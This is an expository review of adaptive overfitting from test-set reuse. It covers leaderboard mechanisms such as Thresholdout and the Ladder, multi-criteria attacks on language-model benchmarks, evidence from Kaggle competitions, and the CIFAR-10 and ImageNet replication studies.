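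Dwork and colleagues tested Thresholdout on pure noise. They generated 10,000 training examples and 10,000 holdout examples, each with 10,000 random attributes and a label decided by coin toss. Their simulated analyst looked for attributes that correlated with the label in the same direction in both sets, took the 500 strongest and combined them by majority vote into a classifier. Without Thresholdout, the classifier scored over 63% on the holdout, although its true accuracy was 50%. Cross-validation would not have prevented this, because the analyst would still have used the same data to choose the attributes and to test the classifier.

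When the analyst used Thresholdout, the overfitting to the holdout essentially disappeared, although the reported accuracy could still be off by about four points, the size of the threshold. In a second experiment, 20 of the attributes carried a weak real signal, and the analyst still found a good classifier despite the noise.

The experiment used smaller settings than the proof requires, and Dwork and colleagues say that the proof's values are not meant for direct use. The formula in their theorem shows why. Guaranteeing 1,000 answers to within five percentage points, with 95% confidence and a budget of ten, requires about 69 million holdout examples. For 1,000 models fixed in advance, about 2,100 would be enough. The theorem is best read as a proof that safe reuse is possible, while the experiment suggests that it may require far fewer examples in practice.

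### The Ladder

A leaderboard has an easier job than Thresholdout, because it does not need an accurate score for every model. It only needs one for the best model so far. Blum and Hardt built the Ladder around this difference. The organiser chooses a step size, and for each submission the server does the following:

1. It computes the model's score on the hidden test set.
2. If the score beats the published best by more than the step, it publishes the new score, rounded to a multiple of the step.
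3. Otherwise, it shows the old best score again.

Suppose the step is one point and the best published score is 80%. The developer of a model that scores 80.7% sees 80% again, while a model that scores 81.3% raises the published score to 81%. A competitor who submits random variations mostly learns that none of them was a clear improvement.

Blum and Hardt measure success by the leaderboard error, the largest gap at any point in the contest between the published best score and the true accuracy of the best model submitted so far. Their proof again uses a tree of possible submissions, but this tree is much smaller because, with a step of size η, the published score can rise only about 1/η times. A list of the rounds in which the score rose, with the new value each time, captures all the feedback in about (1/η) log(*k*/η) bits, however many submissions failed to raise the score.

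A smaller step size η lets the published score rise more times, and the extra feedback adds an error of about √(1/(η*n*)), ignoring logarithms. A larger step makes the published score coarser, which adds an error of about η. The two errors are equal when η³ is about 1/*n*, so the leaderboard error is of order *n* to the power −1/3, or (log(*kn*)/*n*)^(1/3) with the logarithm included.

The guarantee is loose for test sets of ordinary size. With 4,000 examples and 400 submissions, Blum and Hardt's inequality bounds the error at 21 points with 95% confidence, even with the best step size. That is twice the error the majority-vote attack causes on a leaderboard with exact scores. The Ladder is better when *k* is very large. With a million submissions, its bound rises only to about 26 points, while the attack on exact scores would recover nearly every label.

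In simulations, the Ladder did much better than its guarantee. Blum and Hardt used a version without a fixed step, in which a new model must beat the old best by one standard error of the difference between them. If two models are both right or both wrong on 85% of 4,000 examples, this margin is about 0.6 percentage points. They also adapted the attack to the Ladder by combining only the sheets that set a record. The final score was still no further off than the score of the luckiest of *k* random sheets would be. Records among random sheets soon become rare. Even if any improvement counted, only six or seven of 400 would set one on average.

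Blum and Hardt also replayed 1,785 submissions from a Kaggle contest on photo quality, using 3,600 public and 8,400 private examples. The Ladder barely changed the rankings, and in the private top ten only sixth and eighth place swapped. Because the contest had little overfitting to begin with, the replay shows that the Ladder did little harm to an honest contest, but not that it helps. The swap also meant little, since only the submissions in eighth and ninth place differed significantly from the leader when Blum and Hardt tested the ten leading public submissions on the private data.

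One weakness of the Ladder is that, if it runs separately for each account, a competitor can get more feedback by using several accounts. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) estimates that *M* accounts require a test set of about *M*/ε³ examples for an error of ε, up to logarithmic factors. Blum and Hardt suggest avoiding this by running one Ladder for each place on the leaderboard, regardless of who submits.

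Hardt found a subtler attack in 2017, which works if the attacker already knows the answers to many easy questions. The attacker starts by getting all of these wrong on purpose, then corrects a few more on each new sheet while guessing the hard questions at random. Every sheet sets a record, so the server publishes its score. The attacker then subtracts the part of the score that comes from the easy questions to see how accurate the guesses were.

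If the step is of order *n* to the power −1/3, the attacker can set about *n* to the power 1/3 records. Using that number as *k* in the formula √(*k*/*n*) gives an error of order *n* to the power −1/3, the same as the Ladder's guarantee. Hardt proves that no leaderboard rule can do better if the scores it publishes stay close to the actual test scores.

His remedy, the Shaky Ladder, adds random noise both to the comparison with the old best and to any score it publishes. This lowers the worst-case error to order *n* to the power −0.4, up to logarithms. A test set ten times as large would cut the error by a factor of 2.5, compared with 2.2 for the original Ladder and 3.2 for models fixed in advance. In simulations, noise with a standard deviation three times the standard error of a random sheet's score mostly neutralised the attack. On 4,000 examples, that standard deviation is 2.4 points,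 so the noise would often be larger than the improvements competitors are trying to make.

The table below leaves out constants and most logarithms. Its last column shows how the test set must grow with the number of submissions to keep the error the same.

| Feedback | Worst-case error | Growth of the test set |
|---|---|---|
| Exact scores for *k* models fixed in advance | √(log *k* / *n*) | log *k* |
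| Exact scores for *k* adaptively chosen models | √(*k* / *n*) | *k* |
| Noisy scores for *k* adaptively chosen models | *k*^(1/4) / √*n* | √*k* |
| Ladder | 1 / *n*^(1/3) | log *k* |
| Shaky Ladder | 1 / *n*^(0.4) | log *k* |

All these rules need hidden labels, so they cannot protect the test data on a platform such as OpenML.

### Why ordinary research may be safer than the worst case

Few benchmarks use a Ladder, and researchers have reused some popular ones for years. As Mania and colleagues point out, if errors of order √(*k*/*n*) were common in practice, test sets would quickly lose their value.

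Blum and Hardt suggest that researchers may "effectively simulate" the Ladder without knowing it. Suppose a researcher sees every exact score but changes course only when a model beats the previous best by at least a point. Their next model will be the same as it would have been under a Ladder with a one-point step, so the tree of possible submissions is just as small and the same guarantee applies.

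This is a good explanation for people who ignore small differences, but many do not. A researcher who drops every change that lowers the score by a tenth of a point is using feedback that a Ladder would hide, and so is a program that searches automatically for the best hyperparameters. The many small rises in the SWE-bench Verified record suggest that people notice small gains. A research field also has many people, so it is more like a competitor with many accounts, unless everyone reacts only to the shared record.

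The worst-case bias from reusing a test set is also smaller when each question has more possible answers. A random guess is right half the time on a yes/no question but only once in *m* with *m* classes, so random answer sheets reveal less about the labels. Feldman, Frostig and Hardt (2019), in *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse*, prove that this bias is at most of order √(*k*/(*mn*)), up to logarithms, until *k* becomes large. For ImageNet's 1,000 classes, this lowers the limit by a factor of about 30. The result doesn't help benchmarks that mark each answer as right or wrong and whose questions have only two possible answers.

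Mania and colleagues' explanation is that real models make similar mistakes, whereas the attack depends on answer sheets whose mistakes are independent. These explanations are compatible, and none rules out deliberate overfitting.

### When many models can be the best

The Ladder assumes a single ranking. Leaderboards for language models often report separate scores for several tasks, and different users care about different tasks. In *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (September 2026), Allouah and Duchi examine what happens when users can choose how much weight to give each criterion.

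Suppose three models arrive in turn, with these accuracies on two tasks:

| Model | Task 1 | Task 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 10% |
| B | 60% | 60% |
| C | 10% | 90% |

Model B beats A by 60% to 50% when the tasks count equally. Model C then beats both on the second task alone. Each model has set a record under some weighting, so a leaderboard that serves all its users must take account of all three. A Ladder that checked only equal weights would have rejected C, the best model for anyone who cares only about the second task.

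Allouah and Duchi's key quantity is frontier capacity, the largest number of models that can arrive one after another, each becoming the best by a set margin under at least one permitted weighting. With a single score and a margin of five points, the capacity is about 20, because accuracy cannot rise by five points more often than that. When users can choose any weights, the capacity can grow exponentially with the number of criteria. Once it reaches *k*, every submission can set a record under some weighting, so a rule that publishes only records can end up publishing every result.

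Under their theorem, the test set needed for a fixed level of accuracy and confidence grows in proportion to log *k* for any fixed number of criteria, as with an ordinary Ladder. Once the number of criteria reaches a constant multiple of log *k*, the test set must grow in proportion to √*k*, as if the leaderboard had to give an accurate score for every submission. Going from 1,000 to a million submissions doubles log *k* but multiplies √*k* by about 32.

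The proof describes an attacker who uses the leaderboard to read the hidden data. The attacker prepares a series of submissions, each certain to be the best under its own weighting, and adds to each a small component whose score depends on chance features of the test set. Because each submission wins, the leaderboard has to publish a score that includes this component.

Publishing only the winner's name does not solve the problem, because an attacker can submit pairs of models, one with the unknown component and one with a known score, and narrow down the unknown value from a series of winners. But if users can compare models on only one criterion at a time, the capacity grows only in proportion to the number of criteria. The test set then needs to grow like √*k* only when there are about as many criteria as submissions. Separate task rankings are therefore much safer in theory than a page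 where users can set any weights.

Allouah and Duchi also give a rule for several criteria, the Frontier Ladder. It keeps a submission only if it clearly improves the best value under some permitted weighting, and it adds noise to what it publishes. Its guarantee matches the theorem up to logarithms and constants, but the √*k* growth remains when there are many criteria.

The theorem leaves its constants unspecified, so it does not determine how many criteria are too many for a real benchmark. In the paper's simulation, with 2,000 test examples and 4,096 submissions, every random predictor could set a record only once there were 36 criteria. Real benchmarks tend to have fewer, so the paper also tests the attack on four sets of archived language-model results, each with between five and ten criteria.

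### Attacks on language-model benchmarks

For each benchmark, Allouah and Duchi chose two language models with complementary mistakes. They then created thousands of routers, each of which randomly picks one of the two models to answer each prompt. A router is like a random answer sheet because its choice is a coin toss on prompts where only one of the models is right. The archives contained each model's score on every prompt, so Allouah and Duchi could score the routers without running the models again.

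They submitted the same routers under two kinds of feedback. With single-score feedback, the attacker saw a router's overall score only if it set a new record. With feedback on undominated models, the attacker saw the task scores of every router that no earlier submission had dominated, where dominating means being at least as good on every task and better on at least one. The attacker then combined the useful routers into a final router by majority vote.

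The experiment was repeated 250 times for each benchmark, with the examples split differently each time into a reused test set and a held-out one. The gaps below are 90th percentiles of the largest gap during each trial between the published best score and the best score on the held-out set, so one trial in ten was worse. A trial counted as a false winner if the final router beat or tied every genuine model on the reused set but not on the held-out set. LiveBench, a benchmark that regularly replaces its questions, received 2,048 submissions and the others 32,768.

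| Benchmark | Criteria | Reused examples | Gap, undominated models | Gap, single score | False winners, undominated models | False winners, single score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELM Capabilities | 5 | 1,064 | 6.4 points | 3.9 points | 93.2% | 56.0% |
| LiveBench | 6 | 204 | 10.5 points | 7.2 points | 88.4% | 76.0% |
| HELM Lite | 10 | 2,721 | 4.6 points | 2.0 points | 99.2% | 0.8% |
| Open LLM Leaderboard | 6 | 1,278 | 11.9 points | 3.5 points | 100% | 61.2% |
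| Average | | | 8.4 points | 4.1 points | 95.2% | 48.5% |

On average, the richer feedback raised the gap from 4.1 to 8.4 points and the share of trials with a false winner from 49% to 95%. HELM Lite is the clearest example of how this happens. With single-score feedback, routers set a record only about twice in total across all 250 trials, so the attacker learned almost nothing. With the richer feedback, the attacker saw the task scores of about 13,000 routers in each trial.

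The single-score gaps do not measure overfitting alone. On HELM Lite, the gap was two points even though the attack received almost no feedback, so that gap must come mainly from ordinary sampling differences between the two sets of examples. The difference between the two kinds of feedback is better evidence of what the richer feedback adds. It ranges from 2.5 points on HELM Capabilities to 8.5 on the Open LLM Leaderboard.

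The attacks distorted the rankings as well as the scores. With the richer feedback on HELM Capabilities, the final router, ranked against 68 genuine models, had an average rank of 1.3 on the reused examples and 5.7 on the held-out ones. No final router came first on the held-out examples in any trial on any benchmark.

Requiring a clear margin before releasing feedback reduced false winners but did not eliminate them. With a margin of half a point on HELM Capabilities, false winners fell to 67% under the richer feedback and 8% under the single score. Larger margins reduced them further but began to hide real improvements.

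Allouah and Duchi say that their attacks show that a vulnerability exists, but not how often it arises in ordinary model development. The attacks needed thousands of submissions made solely for that purpose, far more than the 173 entries on SWE-bench Verified. Developers usually consider more than small differences in test scores when choosing models, and their models share many more mistakes than random routers do.

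In another respect, the attacks used less information than many real leaderboards publish, because those leaderboards show the task scores of every model, including the dominated ones. Evidence from single-score benchmarks such as ImageNet cannot establish how much this matters. Allouah and Duchi propose tracing which comparisons guide the design of later models, then checking whether the resulting gains persist on fresh examples.

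## What competition records show

Kaggle competitors see their public scores throughout a contest but their private scores only after it closes, so each competition is a natural experiment on test-set reuse. If the organiser splits the test set at random, both parts come from the same source, so a difference between a model's public and private scores must be due to chance, selection bias or adaptive overfitting, not distribution shift.

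### A study of 120 competitions

Roelofs and colleagues made the first large study of these records in 2019, when Kaggle listed 1,461 active and completed competitions. They kept classification contests that had at least 1,000 submissions before the deadline and used a scoring measure shared by at least ten contests, which left 120 contests and five measures. They looked most closely at the 34 contests scored by accuracy, which they examined in three steps.

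The analysis began with a plot of every submission's private accuracy against its public accuracy. If competitors were overfitting the public examples, later submissions would keep gaining public accuracy while their private accuracy stalled. In 33 of the 34 contests, the points instead followed the diagonal line where the two scores are equal.

They then looked only at the top 10% of submissions by public accuracy, which had probably adapted most to the public examples. This is a demanding test, because selection bias alone would inflate these scores, but the gaps were still small. In a contest run by the insurer Allstate, public scores were about one percentage point too high, on accuracies of around 55%. In a speech recognition contest, public scores were too low by about the same amount.

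Finally, Roelofs and colleagues tested whether chance could explain the gaps. For each submission, they held the total number of mistakes fixed and imagined dividing the test set at random into parts of the same sizes as the original ones. The p-value is the probability that such a division produces a gap at least as large as the observed one. If chance were the only cause, about 5% of p-values would fall below 0.05, 10% below 0.1, and so on.

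The Allstate contest had 59,657 public and 139,199 private examples, so at 55% accuracy the gap between public and private scores has a standard error of 0.24 percentage points. A one-point gap has a p-value of about 0.00004. In a student contest with 90 public and 210 private examples, the standard error at 80% accuracy is five points, so a one-point gap could easily be due to chance.

Three of the four accuracy contests with the most submissions had more small p-values than chance would produce. The top 10% of submissions had the smallest p-values, followed by all submissions and then each team's first submission. Adaptive overfitting would produce this order, but selection bias may explain part of it. Roelofs and colleagues also point out that the test treats each submission as if it had its own random split. But all submissions share one split, so hundreds of similar models can have the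 same lucky or unlucky gap.

Results in the fourth contest, on predicting how people vote, roughly matched the chance model despite 35,247 submissions. It is unclear how much this proves, because the paper gives about 249,000 examples for each part in one place and 696 in another. If the smaller number is right, the gap has a standard error of about 2.6 points, and a point or two of overfitting could easily go undetected.

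### Results by measure, and the exceptions

Of the other four measures, AUC is the chance that a model gives a random positive case a higher score than a random negative one. MAP@K grades ranked lists of up to K suggestions. Log loss and its multiclass version score predicted probabilities and penalise a model most heavily when it is confident and wrong. Meta Kaggle does not include individual predictions, so Roelofs and colleagues could not calculate p-values for these measures and relied on the plots. Most again followed the diagonal. The top 10% varied more, but without error bars they could not tell overfitting from noise.

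| Measure | Contests | Exceptions | Causes that Roelofs and colleagues found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 34 | 5 | Very small test sets (3), non-random splits (2) |
| AUC | 40 | 6 | Splits by person (2) or date (1), split known to competitors (1), extra test data released by mistake (1), extreme cases only in the private part (1) |
| MAP@K | 17 | 3 | Split known to competitors (3) |
| Log loss | 15 | 1 | Two stages with different test data, and outside training data allowed |
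| Multiclass log loss | 14 | 4 | Test data released in two stages (3), no separate public part (1) |

In most of the accuracy contests, the average gap across all submissions was between −2 and +2 points and as likely to be negative as positive. The five exceptions had larger positive gaps. Three had only 300, 418 and 500 test examples in total. A fourth had about 4,000 brain recordings, but from only seven people. In the fifth, where robots identified floor surfaces from motion data, the organisers had cut continuous recordings into pieces and had not divided them between the two parts truly at random. In all five, the gap was smaller among the best submissions, whereas adaptive overfitting should make it larger.

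Roelofs and colleagues found little evidence of substantial overfitting, with effects on accuracy typically below one point. They suggested that distribution shift may be a more pressing problem than test-set reuse.

The conclusion is convincing for large, randomly split test sets, but the explanations for the 19 exceptions are weaker. The researchers looked for flaws after seeing the gaps, and they do not say how many of the other 101 contests had similar flaws without a large gap. At least one of those 101 did, with only 50 public and 50 private examples.

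One reviewer of Roelofs and colleagues' paper at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, objected to setting aside non-random splits. A model that reads brain recordings, for example, has to work on new people, so dividing the data by person is the right test. A random split would make the model look better than it is. In this reviewer's experience, adaptive overfitting is particularly bad when data are close to a random sample but not quite one. The study provides little evidence about such cases.

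Another reviewer asked whether small test sets explained the overfitting, and what minimum size the researchers would recommend. In the published paper, Roelofs and colleagues plot the average gap against test-set size for 32 contests and suggest at least 10,000 examples, though they say reliable advice would need a broader investigation. The plot cannot separate overfitting from noise, because all submissions to a contest share the same split of the test data, and averaging over thousands of them does not remove chance differences between the two parts. Even with 10,000 examples split equally, the gap at 80% accuracy has a standard error of 0.8 percentage points.

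The same reviewer proposed a more precise conclusion, that the evidence for overfitting is strong but its extent is mild. The mild extent is well supported, but the claim of strong evidence relies on the p-values, which are hard to interpret because of the shared split.

### Later competitions

Bönisch and Losaria compared public and private scores across Kaggle's competitions up to 2025. For each contest, they averaged the absolute difference between each participant's two scores and divided it by the range of public scores. The result was usually 5–10%, which they read as a sign of solid generalisation. If public scores ranged from 50% to 90%, this would be an average difference of two to four percentage points.

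This figure does not measure overfitting. An absolute difference counts a rise on the private part the same as a fall, so a small test set gives a high figure even if nobody overfits. One very poor submission can also lower the figure by widening the range of public scores.

Their exceptions are more informative:

- In a contest to classify brain tumours from scans, with only about 310 samples, scores were almost indistinguishable from random guessing.
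- In Optiver's contest on stock closing prices, competitors could tune their models against fixed public data, but the private scores came from later market data. Public scores approached perfection while private scores improved only slightly.
- In M5 Forecasting, competitors predicted daily sales at Walmart. Sales had risen from May to June in each of the previous five years, so many teams multiplied their forecasts by a factor such as 1.02 or 1.05, which improved their public scores. In June 2016 the pattern broke. Some teams in the public top 100 plummeted, and teams that had avoided the multipliers rose by 1,000 to 5,000 places.

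The last two cases combine tuning with distribution shift. The M5 multipliers fitted the public period well because the trend was real at the time. If the same days had been split randomly, the multipliers would probably have improved scores on the private part too, and the contest would have shown little sign of overfitting by the standards of the 2019 study.

*Predicting drug approvals* describes a Novartis contest with about 3,000 submissions in which public and private scores nearly matched. The private score was calculated on the complete test set, including the public examples, so the two scores would have agreed to some extent even if teams had overfitted.

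*Results and Retrospective Analysis of the CODS 2025 AssetOpsBench Challenge* (Patel, Shyalika and colleagues, 2026) reports much worse agreement between public and hidden scores in a contest for AI agents that handle industrial maintenance. Average planning scores fell from 54.0 on the public tasks to 42.7 on the hidden ones. Execution scores, which measure how well agents carry out a plan, had a correlation of −0.13 between the two sets.

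However, each set had only 11 tasks, so a single task was worth about nine points, and the hidden tasks involved new kinds of equipment. The drop in planning scores could therefore be due to overfitting, distribution shift or noise. Patel and colleagues conclude that public execution scores do not predict hidden performance, but data from 13 teams do not rule out a moderate correlation, such as 0.4.

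The most extreme case is a small contest described in *Machine Learning Applications in Head and Neck Radiation Oncology*. The leader on the public leaderboard had a perfect AUC of 1.0 but finished last on the private leaderboard with 0.52, barely better than guessing.

### One entry, change by change

Contest-wide averages do not show which of a competitor's decisions were sound. In *Frame geometry, fascicle extrapolation and leaderboard overfitting in muscle ultrasound*, Kooklan (2026) traced which decisions were sound in his own entry to a Kaggle contest that closed in November 2026. Competitors measured muscle thickness and the angle and length of muscle fibre bundles in ultrasound images (frames). The public score used 103 frames and the private score used 206.

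The score averages the three errors after dividing each by a tolerance, such as six degrees for the angle, so lower is better. A change of 0.01 in the score corresponds to 0.18 degrees of average angle error. Because the three errors are added together, Kooklan could isolate the effect of a single change. He collected 65 pairs of entries that differed in only one way and checked whether each change affected the score in the same direction on both sets of frames.

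| Size of the public effect | Changes | Same direction on the private frames |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 or more | 29 | 23 (79%) |
| 0.003 to 0.01 | 15 | 10 (67%) |
| Below 0.003 | 21 | 12 (57%) |

Kooklan tried 20 corrections late in the contest and chose most of them for public gains of 0.002 to 0.004. He estimates the typical noise in their public effects at 0.005 to 0.008, and puts the chance that gains that small point the right way at about 60–70%. Nine of the 20 corrections kept their direction, which is no better than the 50% expected from tossing a coin, so the smallest effects carried almost no information.

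The corrections in his main final entry improved the public score by 0.0092 but worsened the private score by 0.0003. He also built a simpler entry to guard against overfitting, but chose its length adjustment using the same public frames. That adjustment improved the public score by 0.004 and worsened the private score by 0.006.

Larger effects on the public score were more reliable but could still reverse on the private frames. Kooklan kept an old model because two newer versions made the public score worse by 0.014 and 0.009. On the private frames, the newer versions' angle measurements improved the score by 0.012 and 0.005.

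Tuning still helped overall. The public error fell by 0.067 between an early version of his own pipeline and the best one, and the private error fell by 0.038, more than half as much. His main entry, which also used other competitors' public code, finished 69th of 690 teams. Its error was 0.239 on the public frames and 0.276 on the private ones.

This is one person's entry, and the 65 comparisons are not a random sample of changes. They are not independent either, since they started from only 13 base entries. The private score is also noisy because it is based on 206 frames. Kooklan says the threshold of about 0.01 applies only to this entry and score. The general pattern fits the 2019 study, which found its largest gaps mainly where test sets were small.

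### How a small gap can reorder the leaders

A large change in ranking between the public and private leaderboards is known on Kaggle as a shake-up. It can happen even when the average gap is tiny. In this invented example, the public part has 2,000 examples and the private part 8,000:

| Team | Public accuracy | Public rank | Private accuracy | Private rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 85.4% | 1 | 84.9% | 4 |
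| B | 85.3% | 2 | 85.2% | 2 |
| C | 85.2% | 3 | 84.8% | 5 |
| D | 85.1% | 4 | 85.4% | 1 |
| E | 85.0% | 5 | 85.1% | 3 |

The average score falls by 0.12 points, but the public leader drops to fourth and the fourth team wins. This can happen without overfitting. If two equally good models are both right or both wrong on 95% of examples, the difference between their scores has a standard error of 0.5 points on the public part and 0.25 on the private part. All five public scores lie within 0.4 points of each other, so their order is mostly luck. In a contest among 100 equally good teams, the public leader would on average finish around 50th on the private part.

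Roelofs and colleagues declined a reviewer's request to report how well the contests preserved rankings, because noise can cause large changes in rank without any adaptive overfitting. This was reasonable for a study of overfitting, but their reassuring conclusion is therefore mainly about scores and does not show who deserved to win.

In WattBot 2025, a Kaggle contest on answering questions about AI's energy use, many teams changed rank between the public and private leaderboards. According to *KohakuRAG* (2026), a paper by the winning team, the average score of the 66 teams fell by only 0.011, compared with the public leader's score of 0.902. The leader stayed first, but the team in 21st place rose to second and the team in fifth fell to 17th. The public top ten lost 0.032 on average, while teams below 50th place gained 0.013.

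*KohakuRAG* mainly attributes this to differences between the public and private questions. Chance would produce much the same pattern, since a high public score usually includes some good luck and a low one some bad luck. Selection bias and adaptive overfitting could both add to the fall at the top, but the leaderboard alone doesn't show how much each contributes.

Close finishes are common. Varoquaux and Cheplygina (2022), in *Machine learning for medical imaging*, examined eight Kaggle contests on medical images. They measured noise as the spread of differences between public and private scores, and compared it with the winner's margin over the entry at the edge of the top 10%. In five contests, the noise was larger than the margin. In a sixth, on marking collapsed lungs in images, scores fell from the public to the private test data by more than the margin. Only two winners were clearly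 ahead of the rest of the top 10%.

Competitors can also discard their best model because of such noise. In *A Verifiable Search Is Not a Learnable Chain-of-Thought* (2026), a competitor in a Kaggle contest on reasoning puzzles reports that their best private score, 0.860, came from a submission with a public score of only 0.844. Their best public scores were between 0.852 and 0.856, so choosing by public score would have rejected that submission. Another model they tested, which anyone could download, had a public score of 0.856 and a private score of 0.832.

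### Why competitions may not represent other benchmarks

Competitions usually last for months, while researchers may reuse a popular benchmark for years. During that time, researchers publish their best models and others build on them, so choices based on the same test examples can accumulate across generations of models. A competition ends this process early when it closes. The difference is not simply how many models people test, since one contest in the 2019 study, on predicting loan defaults, received 132,097 submissions.

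Competitors also know that a private set will decide the result, so they have a reason to distrust small public gains and to check their models on their own validation data. Based on their findings, Roelofs and colleagues question whether limiting test-set reuse makes results more reliable. This is hard to judge from their data, because Kaggle competitions already limit submissions and keep the final test set hidden.

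A private set drawn from the same source does not reveal contamination either. If the entire test set is online with its answers, a model can gain equally on the public and private parts, and the gap between the two scores stays at zero. In a Kaggle contest on classifying cancer mutations, a team found the test data and labels on a public website, and the organisers had to add a second stage with new data.

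Some competitors try to raise their public score anyway. *Towards impactful challenges* (2023) describes one who used a program to submit slightly altered versions of his entry five times a day, the most the platform allowed. This was much cruder than a majority-vote attack, since he only waited for a lucky score, but he finished first on the public leaderboard and seventh on the private one. On a standing leaderboard without a private ranking, he would have stayed first until someone beat that score.

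## What happens when an old test set is rebuilt with fresh data

Kaggle holds back part of each contest's test data, but most research benchmarks do not. To check such a benchmark for overfitting, researchers can build a second test set by repeating the steps that produced the first, with the same source, labelling instructions and rules for choosing examples. They then run existing models on it without further training, and check how far each score falls and whether the models keep their order. Because the models predate the new examples, the new scores are free of adaptive overfitting. But scores may also fall because the new examples are harder than the old ones.

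### The new CIFAR-10 and ImageNet test sets

CIFAR-10 has 60,000 small photographs in ten classes, such as airplanes, cats and trucks. Its creators took them from Tiny Images, a collection of 80 million images that search engines had returned for about 75,000 keywords. In *Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2018) traced every CIFAR-10 image back to its keyword so that they could match the mix within each class. The most common airplane keyword, for example, is "stealth_bomber", so a new set full of airliners would have been a different test. They drew new images from the 25 most common keywords in each class, in matching proportions.

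CIFAR-10's creators had paid students to pick suitable images and then checked the students' choices. Two of the researchers rebuilding the test set took over these roles and followed the original instructions. One picked about 9,000 candidates and the other removed unclear ones. The final set had about 2,000 images, none a near-duplicate of a CIFAR-10 image. The researchers ran no classifier on the new images until the set was complete.

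In 2019, Recht and colleagues did the same for ImageNet, using Flickr photographs from a similar period. At least ten workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, judged whether each photograph showed a given category. The share who said it did is the photograph's selection frequency. The researchers also measured this for a sample of the old images, then chose ten new images for each of the 1,000 categories so that their selection frequencies matched those of the old ones.

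Every model lost accuracy on the new images, by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 11 to 14 on ImageNet. Sampling error cannot explain drops this large. The table shows some of the models, which span about a decade of research:

| Benchmark | Model | Old accuracy | New accuracy | Drop (points) | Old rank | New rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | PyramidNet with AutoAugment | 98.4% | 95.5% | 2.9 | 1 | 1 |
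| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-110 | 93.5% | 85.2% | 8.3 | 23 | 24 |
| CIFAR-10 | Random features | 85.6% | 73.1% | 12.5 | 31 | 31 |
| ImageNet | PNASNet | 82.9% | 72.2% | 10.7 | 1 | 3 |
| ImageNet | NASNet-A | 82.5% | 72.2% | 10.3 | 4 | 1 |
| ImageNet | ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 67.0% | 11.3 | 21 | 21 |
| ImageNet | AlexNet (2012) | 56.5% | 44.0% | 12.5 | 64 | 64 |

The old score predicts the new one closely. With accuracies in percent, the best-fitting lines are:

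CIFAR-10: new accuracy = 1.69 × old accuracy − 72.7

ImageNet: new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2

The order of the models also changed little. On ImageNet, PNASNet fell from first to third and NASNet-A rose from fourth to first, but only 0.4 points had separated them on the old images. On the new images, they scored the same to one decimal place. These results show that the ranking of already trained image classifiers was stable, except among closely matched models at the top. The ImageNot experiment at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems instead compared designs that had been retrained.

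### What the slope of the line shows

Any part of the later models' gains that came from fitting the old test images would disappear on new ones. For example, if half of every point gained were specific to the old test set, a line plotting new accuracy against old accuracy would have a slope of 0.5. From AlexNet to PNASNet, ImageNet accuracy rose by 26.4 points on the old images and 28.2 points on the new ones. Recht and colleagues therefore consider adaptive overfitting an unlikely cause of the drops in accuracy between the old and new test sets.

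They admit that the slope cannot reveal a loss that affects every model equally. If reuse of the test set had raised all the old scores by three points, the line would be lower but just as steep. (Researchers have since looked for such a loss by deliberately tuning models on the old CIFAR-10 test set and rescoring them on the new one.)

A harder test alone can also make the line steeper, because a model that is nearly perfect on the old images tends to lose fewer points. The best CIFAR-10 models look worse when compared by error rate. The top model's error rate nearly tripled, from 1.6% to 4.5%, while the random-features model's less than doubled, from 14.4% to 26.9%.

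Recht and colleagues suggest a simple model that deals with this problem. Each image has a difficulty and each classifier has a skill, and the chance of a correct answer depends on the difference between them. If difficulties follow a normal distribution, then:

Φ⁻¹(new accuracy) = *u* × Φ⁻¹(old accuracy) + *v*

Here Φ⁻¹, the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution, stretches the scale near 0% and 100%. Making every image harder by the same amount changes *v* but leaves the slope *u* at one. The slope on this scale is 1.00 between the random-features model and the top CIFAR-10 model, and 0.94 between AlexNet and PNASNet.

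Strong adaptive overfitting would have pushed these slopes well below one, so the main conclusion still holds. But the CIFAR-10 slope of 1.69 mostly reflects a harder test, not a special ability of later models to handle new images. ImageNet's slope of 0.94 could come from slight overfitting or from a wider spread of difficulty among the new images.

### The dispute over image selection

Recht and colleagues attribute the drops mainly to distribution shift. Retuning the models' hyperparameters for the new CIFAR-10 images recovered only about 0.6 points. On ImageNet, they built two more test sets from the same pool of photographs, choosing images that more workers had selected. All three sets had correct labels, but the results were very different:

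| Average selection frequency of the new images | Average change in accuracy |
|---|---|
| 73% | −11.8 points |
| 85% | −3.2 points |
| 93% | +2.1 points |

Choosing different correctly labelled photographs therefore changed accuracy by about 14 points, as much as the gap between the best and worst of the tested convolutional networks (the standard design for image recognition) that came after AlexNet. It remained puzzling that the main new set was harder than the old one, because its average selection frequency was 73%, against 71% for the old images, so it should have been no harder.

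Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, found a likely reason. With only about ten workers per image, selection frequencies are noisy. Most photographs in the Flickr pool are poor examples of their category, so one that nine out of ten workers selected is often a mediocre photograph that scored well by chance. An old ImageNet image with the same nine votes is more likely to be a clear example, because it had already passed an earlier selection. They compare this to tossing fair coins ten times each and keeping those that land heads every time, which match two-headed coins so far but will land tails about half the time in later tosses.

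Engstrom and colleagues showed each old and new image to 40 workers. The old images now had the higher average selection frequency, 85.2% compared with 80.7% for the new ones. Reweighting the new images to match the old ones on selection frequency cut the average drop in accuracy from 11.7 points to 5.7. A statistical model that also corrected for the noise from having only 40 votes per image cut it to 3.6 points, plus or minus 1.5.

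They had paid their workers more and required a good record, which may explain why their selection frequencies are higher overall. But they also found the bias in the original votes. When they repeated the selection using five workers' votes per image, the selection frequency was 2–3 points higher in those votes than in votes they had set aside.

This makes distribution shift a more convincing explanation for most of the drop, but it weakens the argument from the slope. After the correction, the slope for ImageNet is 1.01 ± 0.09 on the ordinary accuracy scale, so a true slope of 0.92 would still fit the data. In that case, about two of the 26.4 points gained between AlexNet and PNASNet would be specific to the old images. Engstrom and colleagues could not tell how much of the remaining 3.6-point drop comes from adaptive overfitting and how much from other differences between the images.

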